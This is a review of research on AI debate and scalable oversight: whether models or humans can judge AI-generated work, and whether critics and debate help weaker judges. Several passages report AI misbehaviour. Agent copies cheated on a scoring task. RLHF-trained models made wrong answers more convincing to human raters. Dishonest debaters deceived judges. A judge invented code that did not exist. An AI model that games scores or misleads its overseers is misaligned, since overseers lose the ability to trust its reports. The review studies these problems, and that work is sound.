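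The models could detect obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model was still insensitive to subtler flaws, much as verifiers were to errors in nearly correct solutions.

### Judging whether a question is new

Sinhahajari and colleagues studied an earlier stage of research, when researchers choose a question. They gave models the papers that had most influenced a published study and had them write five research questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the novelty of these questions and of the study's own question. For 50 studies, two human experts also judged whether the published question or GPT-5.5's best question was less obvious.

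The experts preferred the published question in 78% and 56% of cases. Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases and DeepSeek did so in 52%. The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a gap in the literature but were narrow and tied to one background paper.

Part of this contrast may come from the scoring method. With the model judges, GPT-5.5 won if any of its five questions outscored the single published one. Random scores without ties would make it win 83% of the time. The experts compared one question with one question, so GPT-5.5 didn't have this advantage.

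The experts made the same choice 60% of the time, but both usually favoured the published question, so they would have agreed about 49% of the time even if their choices on individual studies were unrelated. The models' agreement with the experts was likewise only a few points above what their overall preferences would produce by chance. The experiment provides good evidence that experts and models lean in opposite directions, but much weaker evidence about whether either can tell which particular questions are new.

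### When the same model writes and judges

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in Baig and colleagues' study, and they also tested it as a judge. On their scale, a 3 means a proposal is as good as one from a researcher on a fellowship, and a 2 means it is surprisingly good for a language model but weak for a person. About half of the 1,071 ratings were 3 or higher, and 14% were 4 or 5. When judging these proposals, Opus 4.6 agreed with the researchers only 45% of the time.

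This comparison is unfair to Opus 4.6 as a judge, so it doesn't show that the model writes proposals better than it judges them. Opus 4.6 had already filtered the proposals. For each question, it wrote 80, graded them with human-written proposals for comparison, and discarded most. An agent running the same model then helped to pick three, with people giving feedback on how diverse they were. So before the test began, Opus 4.6 had probably removed the bad proposals it could recognise.

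A better test would measure whether all this selection produced better proposals. Baig and colleagues ran a similar test, in which researchers compared proposals from the full process with ones that Opus 4.6 wrote without it. The researchers preferred each kind about half the time. The model's judging may have added nothing, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, so they might have missed a real improvement. They did not discuss their choices or report their confidence, the two steps that had made the main labels more reliable. The full process also included background reading and rewriting, so even a clear preference would not have shown the effect of selection alone.

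In a small trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues selected two of 40 model-written proposals and entered them in a real competition for projects in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The people choosing projects did not know that a model had written the two proposals. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Because people made the selection from the 40, the trial is evidence about what a model can produce with human help, not about its judgement.

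Sinhahajari and colleagues also tested one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as both writer and judge. In a follow-up with a revised prompt, the two experts found its questions less obvious than the published ones in only 24% and 36% of cases. When Gemini judged the same questions, it agreed with the experts 30% and 34% of the time. It did badly at both tasks, but the difference between these percentages doesn't measure a gap, because the first pair compares its questions with those of published researchers and the second compares its judgments with the experts'.

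### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

Carrying out a research idea should be a better test of it than asking for opinions, but it takes far more work. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about prompting language models. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher received a random idea within a preferred topic, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares the papers' scores, from 1 to 10, with the scores reviewers had given the ideas alone.

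| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas lost their lead because their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They ended up below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be chance. An idea's initial score was mostly a weak guide to its final score. Among the model's ideas, those first rated more exciting tended to end up rated less exciting than the rest.

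No model acted as a judge, so this study doesn't measure a generator-verifier gap either. But it is evidence that expert opinions about unexecuted ideas, which several other studies use as their standard, can be biased in favour of a model's work. A model trained on such opinions could learn to write ideas that sound effective.

Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and said the idea would be exciting if it did. Afterwards, they complained about poor results, but also about unsuitable metrics, missing comparisons and heavy use of computing power. A critic could probably have found some of these faults in the original plan, and a judge could have checked a complaint about a missing comparison by reading the plan. But no critic could have shown the judge that a method would fail before somebody had tried it.

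Some of the fall came from changes that made the projects affordable. In six of the model's ideas, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of the proposed human raters, which at least one reviewer criticised. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions. All the ideas concerned prompting, and the model dates from 2024, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of research or to current models.

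### Feedback on stories

A critic of creative writing also has to decide which fault matters. Rashkin and colleagues made three damaged copies of each of 326 short stories. They translated one copy into German and back ten times, swapped two neighbouring sentences in another and deleted a sentence from the third. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave feedback on the originals and the damaged copies. Three people rated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback.

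GPT-4 did best. Its suggestions averaged 0.83 out of 1 for whether they would improve the story, 0.76 for whether they would fix its biggest problem, and 0.59 for whether they would repair the planted damage. Across all the models, the score for repairing the damage was 0.58 when back-translation had made the wording awkward, but only 0.37 when a sentence had been deleted and 0.38 when sentences had been swapped. A low score could mean that a model didn't notice the damage or that it noticed but failed to describe it well.

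Models could also label a story perfect. Of the stories Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled perfect, 52% were undamaged, compared with 40% for GPT-4. Random labeling would have scored 25%, since a quarter of all the stories were undamaged. The raters hardly agreed with one another about whether "perfect" was the right label, so whether a story had been damaged is a more reliable standard here than their opinions.

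Even the undamaged stories attracted reasonable suggestions, with feedback averaging 0.63 for whether it would improve the text. A valid objection to a step in a proof usually means that the proof needs repair, but a valid objection to a story may mean only that the writer could have made a different choice. A judge who rejected any work with a genuine fault would therefore reject nearly everything, and the asymmetry condition would fail even if the critic never lied. The judge would have to decide how serious the fault was, which is close to the original question.

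Rashkin and colleagues didn't have the models' own stories rated, so their results can't show a gap in either direction. The models are also old, and the stories are only a few sentences long. Longer works with natural faults would be a harder test, although current models may be much better at it. A model also gets no credit in this kind of test for preferring a story if it can't say why, as with the aesthetic gap described earlier.

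### Explicit criteria and outcome data

There is some evidence that models can judge open-ended work better when researchers tell them what to look for. Baig and colleagues gave models the scoring guide that the human researchers had used, which raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 40% to 55%. Most other models also improved. Adding examples of the researchers' past judgements raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66%, the highest in the study, but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to learn which techniques a particular researcher liked.

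More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and the model improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model tested improved in both settings. Judges may also do better without distracting information. Models tended to favour whichever proposal better answered the question that had prompted it, against the guide's instructions. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

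Specific criteria also helped the critics of stories. When Rashkin and colleagues listed kinds of faults to look for, such as poor coherence or missing information, the score for repairing the planted damage rose from 0.41 to 0.51. Asking for a list of suggestions without naming the kinds of faults did no better than asking for the single biggest problem. A developer could easily give a debate critic a similar checklist.

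In the novelty study, the benefit of a specific criterion is less clear. Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges which question depended less on a single background paper, instead of which was less obvious. The judges' choices then matched one expert's views on obviousness 72–76% of the time, up from 22–28%, and the other expert's 46–50%, up from 34–40%. But always choosing the published question would have matched the experts 78% and 56% of the time. In the follow-up with Gemini's questions, judges using the new criterion matched the experts 42–50% of the time, and always choosing the published question would have matched them 62% and 56%. The criterion corrected the models' general preference for model-written questions, but there is little sign that it helped them judge individual questions.

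Access to earlier research helped a little in judging soundness. Ho and colleagues tested a system that looks up relevant papers before scoring a plan. With a strict threshold for approval, it raised macro-F1 from 49% to 54% on the plans for which it had enough evidence, but it still approved 66% of the unsound ones.

Data about outcomes could help more, because developers could train judges on what happened instead of what reviewers expected. Si and colleagues suggest training models on papers with known results to predict an idea's success. Such a judge could filter ideas before anybody spent 100 hours on them, though published papers would give it few examples of failure.

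When an outcome is quick to measure, a research agent can do well without being a good judge of ideas. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weak one as its teacher. They could test any idea and get a score, where 0 meant the strong model was no better than its teacher and 1 meant it had reached its full potential. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five days. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

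Anthropic concludes that running many cheap experiments may make up for poor taste in ideas, so evaluation could replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. That would count against the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, but the experiment didn't compare how well Claude evaluates ideas with how well it produces them. The copies of Claude succeeded on a problem that Anthropic had picked because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

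The score was also an imperfect measure of what Anthropic wanted. The best method worked on new mathematics tasks (0.94) and partly on new coding tasks (0.47), but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic used it to train Claude Sonnet 4. Some copies cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and had the strong model choose it, without using the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but this required people who understood what the score was supposed to measure.

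Other research agents often get less scrutiny. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% had a reported method for checking whether their ideas were new.

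## Do human judges have the advantage that debate needs?

The designers of debate want a person to be the final judge. The checking condition requires that this person can assess an objection more easily than the original question. The experiments below test this only indirectly, by giving people a critic, a debate or a model's argument and measuring whether their verdicts improve. Better verdicts suggest people can check some of what they read, but they can also improve by trusting a model that knows more than they do.

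### Reviewing code with a critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in some of the code and recorded them. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

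In code where the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, people who started from CriticGPT's comments missed fewer serious problems than people working alone. They did no better than CriticGPT alone, so they added little to detection, but they did remove some false objections. CriticGPT invented bugs or raised trivial complaints much more often than people working alone, and people working with it fell in between. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

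This is some evidence for the checking condition, since people could recognise some of the critic's false objections. But they also failed to reject others that they would not have raised themselves. The contractors who rated the critiques agreed with one another more when they had a description of the known bug, which a debate judge would not have.

All the code in these comparisons contained a known bug, so the comparisons don't test asymmetry. McAleese and colleagues came closer by using ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in such an answer, contractors who read the critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave answers that the first had rated flawless a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably exposed real flaws, but without ground truth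 nobody knows how many sound answers were rated lower because of a false objection.

### Stories that the judge cannot read

In Michael and colleagues' experiments, judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters or consultants had read. Most of the human debaters belonged to a university debate team. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Experts | Debate | Consultancy |
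|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by a margin that was just statistically significant. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). Consultancy with GPT-4 therefore looks safer than it would with a more persuasive model.

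Hiding the text makes the checking condition easier to meet. Judges start at about 50% because they can't know what happens in an invented story, and the software confirms that every quotation is genuine. So the rise from 50% to 84% is good evidence that people can use facts they lacked, but much weaker evidence that they can follow an objection to reasoning they can already see.

The amount of text revealed doesn't explain why debate beat consultancy, though. Judges saw 5.8% of the story in an average human consultancy and 3.5% in a debate. The opponent's contribution was to reveal different passages. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

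The debates also test asymmetry, because each one included a skilled defence of a false answer, and that defence usually lost. When judges got a debate wrong, they had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of cases, which is a failure of checking. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition, which is closer to a failure of asymmetry. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. A mistake could fall into more than one category. Michael and colleagues could not rule out dishonest strategies that their debaters had failed to discover.

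### Debates with a current model and no hidden text

Carro and colleagues removed the hidden text and used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Each of their non-expert human judges read one debate about a little-known scientific or technical development. One debate asked whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported exploratory research. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

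Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. The gain from debate means judges corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, so it supports both checking and asymmetry. However, developers would be training on verdicts that were wrong more than 40% of the time.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would probably have risen even if the judges had ignored the debate and guessed again. Final accuracy under debate and consultancy differed by only nine points. The published percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, and a rough calculation suggests that a nine-point difference could easily arise by chance in groups that small.

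Results from another group of judges are somewhat reassuring. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read a debate, although the gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Discussing the question with one another afterwards did not help. Combining judges' separate verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

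Judges' confidence also helped show which verdicts to trust. Judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering were right in 61% of their verdicts, and in 75% of those they gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could train only on verdicts above that threshold, but would have to discard the other 72%.

### Judges who know that the model is usually right

In these debates and consultancies, a model was equally likely to have to defend each answer. In practice, a judge may know which answer the model prefers and that the model is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position in *Confirmation bias*. They asked participants two-option questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and told them that the model was right most of the time. The model's own answers were right on 75% of the questions.

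In one study, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with a model and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a one-turn debate. They reached 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

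The two-sided arguments helped when the model was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when it was right. This supports both checking and asymmetry, but only tentatively, because they had not planned the analysis in advance. They also examined 72 conversations in which a person got the answer right although the model's own answer was wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person drew out contradictions from the model or combined several pieces of information. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that had learned to deceive consistently.

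In the other study, 106 freelancers each researched 48 questions online, with about 20 minutes per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and its argument. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to look into when checking that argument. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. Ten people who researched the questions without any AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 freelancers.

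People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who confirms several true details in an argument may come to trust its conclusion, even though the error is elsewhere in the argument. Bonuses for correct answers did not remove the effect.

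This study doesn't test checking or asymmetry, because no critic argued against GPT-4's answer. People given a list of things to look up still have to find the flaw themselves, whereas a critic is supposed to point it out. Experts also thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either did alone. On its factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which is a poor strategy for supervising a model that knows more than they do.

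### Evidence, verdicts and small checks

The form of the help matters a great deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), Google DeepMind researchers had people check whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They focused on 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. The fact-checker was right on about 60% of these, and unaided people were right on 69%.

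Showing people only the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy to 73%. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences where its verdict was right, and did not fall on those where it was wrong. When people also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they reached 86% on the sentences it got right, but did worse than people without help on those it got wrong.

One group saw both a case that the sentence was accurate and a case that it was inaccurate. Seeing both neither helped nor hurt, whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right or wrong, so the result doesn't support the checking condition. The false case didn't mislead people, which is what asymmetry requires, but Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored both cases. Neither side could reply to the other, so a full debate might have done better.

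When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who now had practice at the task, unaided accuracy on the whole set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and showing the reasoning, verdicts and confidence together lowered accuracy. An experiment with beginners may therefore overstate how much a critic would help experienced judges.

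More recent results on reliance on AI advice are mixed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people working on 122 low-confidence questions adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Results were more encouraging in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people reviewing legal cases one requirement at a time caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice. Neither experiment had a critic, so neither tests checking or asymmetry, but both bear on how readily a judge would defer to a confident debater.

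Breaking a judgement into small checks may make each one easier, but people can make mistakes on every check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out the consequences mathematically. In a simplified version, a person accepts a claim only if it passes n checks in a row. Let a be the highest probability that a false claim passes any one check, and b the lowest probability that a true claim does, whatever happened on earlier checks. Then

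chance of accepting a false claim ≤ aⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ bⁿ.

Suppose that a is 0.7 and b is 0.95. With five checks, the person accepts at most 17% of false claims and at least 77% of true ones. With ten checks, these bounds fall to 3% and 60%. More checking makes it harder for a false claim to succeed, but it also weakens the guarantee that a true one will survive, which the asymmetry condition protects.

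Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks one, checking one requirement at random finds the conflict only 1% of the time. A critic could point to the conflict, and the organiser would then need only one check. Their analysis includes no critic and no human participants, so it can't show how reliable real judges are. They mention an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. People's judgements of the same step varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

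### Training for human approval

CriticGPT's training rewarded it for critiques that contractors were likely to rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether such rewards make a model's wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual practice of training on human ratings. The study used automatic substitutes for human approval during training. For reading questions, the substitute was a model of human ratings. For programming, it was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. People then judged the answers, and the table shows how often they accepted wrong ones.

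| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly any more accurate. People had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage available, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run. They did not put less effort into the trained model's programs, but those programs were harder to read and often passed every test people wrote.

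People in the experiment had no critic, so it doesn't test checking or asymmetry. It does illustrate the problem with human ratings that debate is meant to address. Training a critic to win approval could make its false objections more convincing in the same way.

Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the software had cut the stories for the reading questions so short that 86–88% of questions had no answer in the part given to the model. The reward model never received the story. Under these conditions, a model has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right.

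Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used general chatbot ratings, with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again and hid them from the model giving rewards, accuracy barely rose above chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference. They did not repeat the part with human judges, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers would still have become more convincing.

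The programming result may hold up better. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But the critics write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an online version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of that effect.

Wen and colleagues reply there that cutting long texts is common in practice. They say they deliberately hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and they compare this with Michael and colleagues' debates, where the judges could not see the story either. The comparison is incomplete, because those judges saw verified quotations from the story, and each debater could point out what the other had left out.

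## Does a larger gap make debate work better?

Elasky and colleagues measured the generator-verifier gap and the benefit of debate with the same five debaters. All five verified answers better than they produced them, but debate beat consultancy with only three. The benefit depended more on whether the critic classified answers better than the judge did.

### Five debaters and their judges

Elasky and colleagues paired each debater with a weaker judge from the same model family. Three of the five pairs worked on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The other two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it exactly to a new grid.

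In each debate, the proposer wrote an answer. A second copy of the same model, the critic, then explained whether it agreed. After two rounds of speeches, the judge decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy and with two shorter formats. In one, the judge saw only the answer, and in the other, only the answer and the critic's opening statement.

The table gives the results in percentage points, using macro-F1 for the last two columns. The verification rates and both gaps are calculated from the study's published results. For the critic-judge gap, the judge saw only the answer.

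| Debater / judge | Task | Solved | Verified | Generator-verifier gap | Critic-judge gap | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 91% | 28 | 18 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 78% | 18 | 12 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 74% | 89% | 16 | 19 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 68% | 80% | 12 | −6 | +1.4 |
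| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 76% | 11 | 1 | −0.2 |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. In those pairings, debate helped mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash accepted a wrong answer in 18.3% of all consultancies and 8.3% of debates, and it rejected a correct one less than 1% of the time in either format.

The critics rarely objected to correct answers. Four of them objected to between 1% and 5%, and Qwen3.5-35B objected to 16%. This is only weak evidence for asymmetry, because the critics were free to agree and nobody had trained them to win.

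### Which gap predicts the benefit?

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic-judge gap predicts where debate helps and the generator-verifier gap does not. But in their table, the three successful debaters also had the three largest generator-verifier gaps, so either gap would have picked them out. With only five pairings, a measure unrelated to debate would also pick them out by chance one time in ten. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis.

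A follow-up experiment gives better evidence because it changed only the judge. The researchers reused the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B but replaced the original judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B. They also tried a simpler judge prompt, without the instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. The answers and critiques stayed the same, so the generator-verifier gap was 16 points throughout.

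| Judge and prompt | Critic-judge gap | Consultancy macro-F1 | Debate macro-F1 | Benefit of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 19 | 69.2% | 83.3% | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 11 | 77.4% | 84.7% | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 5 | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 7 | 82.0% | 83.9% | 1.9 (not significant) |

The same generator-verifier gap therefore came with benefits ranging from 2 to 14 points. The benefit roughly followed the critic-judge gap, but this is partly arithmetic. With a critic, every judge scored close to the critic's own 86%, so the benefit had to be roughly 86% minus the judge's score without a critic.

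The experiment also shows how much the prompt matters. The original instructions had led the smaller judge to overrule correct answers when it saw no critic, which made consultancy look worse. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They didn't try the simpler prompt on the puzzles, so the gains there may also depend on the wording. With gpt-oss, the simpler prompt lowered scores in every format, and debate still gave no benefit.

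### Checking the critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues add the condition that the judge must check the critic's claim and not just summarise it. One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n or above a maximum, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked through the case n = 3. The program accepted s = 3 but built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected the program.

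By contrast, the gpt-oss judge rejected a correct objection. The critic had noticed that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge replied with a table in which the program treated zero as a special case and printed the right answer. The program contained no such special case, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To measure how often judges checked, the researchers had Claude Opus review cases where the judge's verdict was correct and record whether the judge had done its own work. The judges in the three successful pairings did so in 78–100% of cases, with or without a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

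It is less clear that the lack of checking caused the failures. Both judges checked much less with a critic than without one, but scored about the same. Their critics were also no better than they were at classifying answers, so the judges had little to gain from checking them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a judge that doesn't check but has a better critic, though such a judge could still gain by copying the critic. No person verified Claude's reviews, but the fall for gpt-oss is too large to be sampling error.

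Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) have since given more weight to copying. In a June 2026 update in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they write that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping" the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how often it classified answers correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from critics making more mistakes on harder questions. The judge and critic also belong to the same model family and may share blind spots.

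A judge that copies a better critic still produces better training labels if the critic is honest, but it gives no protection against a critic that has learned to win with false objections. Julian Michael, who led the human debates about hidden stories, objected in the comments that the set-up sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both this format and a zero-sum one.

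### How far the result extends

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94–99% of the time. Adding a second consultant with its own answer did not help as much as adding a critic. The larger Qwen judge improved by a statistically insignificant 2 points, and Qwen3-4B got 6 points worse.

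Later speeches may matter more during training. Kenton and colleagues trained models with a deliberately weakened judge in their 2026 experiments on reward hacking. Letting the proposer answer the critique brought accuracy back nearly to the level reached with the ordinary judge and a single critique. Elasky and colleagues tested only untrained debaters, so their result doesn't show that developers can leave rebuttals out of training.

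Michael also asked whether macro-F1 favoured debate, since judges in consultancy agree with the proposer more often. It did not on code and puzzles, where the three successful pairings gained 13–14 points in balanced accuracy and the other two changed by about one point.

The researchers' newer results on mathematics are less convincing. For the larger Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 6.3 points of balanced accuracy. Debate also beat consultancy for gpt-oss, which had shown no benefit on code. But the gpt-oss judge did about as well when it saw only the answer (75.0% macro-F1, against 74.6% in debate), and Qwen3-4B did better that way (62.5% against 57.5%). For these judges, debate looked better than consultancy partly because the consultant's arguments made their verdicts worse.

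These gains also followed a largely negative result. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges tended to accept a plausible argument when both debaters were wrong. The researchers later found ambiguous descriptions, faulty tests or other problems in 57% of the tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark they had used. A critic can correctly predict that a sound program will fail a faulty test, so bad ground truth can make debate look worse than it is. The researchers had good reason to change the tasks, but they also changed the format, and the gains would be more convincing if they were repeated on tasks chosen in advance.

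### Hidden and visible evidence

Earlier experiments had found large benefits from debate when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy.

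Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is a good sign for training because choosing the most persuasive argument resembles rewarding a debater for winning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar gain from actually training debaters, again with the text hidden from judges. However, most of debate's advantage disappeared when judges could read separate consultants' cases for both answers.

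As in the human debates about stories, the judge lacked only the text, and software verified the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compared tasks where the evidence was hidden from the judge with tasks where the judge could see it. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine datasets before four judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but only when consultants had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which is a weak baseline.

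A harder test is whether debate beats letting the judge answer alone. It did so for three of the four judges when an article was hidden from them. On text questions with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest, did worse after a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did slightly better.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did worse.

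This pattern fits the account that Elasky and colleagues gave two years later. The weakest judge may have been unable to use the arguments, while the strongest was at least as capable as the debaters and so had little to learn from them. The fit is loose, because the 2024 study didn't measure how well the debaters classified answers.

Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at debates in which one model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Compared with consultancy, debate made judges much better at rejecting that model's wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting its right ones. Its opponent had to disagree even when the answer was correct. Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree, which may be why debate did not make their judges reject more correct answers.

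### Judges that fall far behind

A larger critic-judge gap gives the judge more to gain, but a judge that is much weaker than the debaters may not be able to follow them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by giving models separate ratings as debaters and as judges. They used Elo, the rating system from chess. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' rating is D, then

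chance of a correct verdict = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by how often people prefer its responses to those of other models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common mistakes, more capable models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters hardly changed, perhaps because both sides improved together. In this data, the danger came from weak judges rather than from strong debaters being especially hard to judge.

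The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the debaters were 400 points ahead of the original judge in general ability, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's responses about 91% of the time. They estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, even with the best number of intermediate steps in which each model helps to oversee a slightly stronger one. Success rates for the three other oversight games in the study were between 9% and 14%. Debate's higher rate is weak evidence that it works better, because a judge that picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play would almost never win the other games. Success rates generally fall further as the gap in general ability grows.

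The 51.7% comes from extending straight lines fitted to the ratings of existing models, and the lines differed between datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, more capable models were hardly better as judges. Engels and colleagues also did not measure the generator-verifier gap, so their study can't show whether a larger gap would slow the decline.

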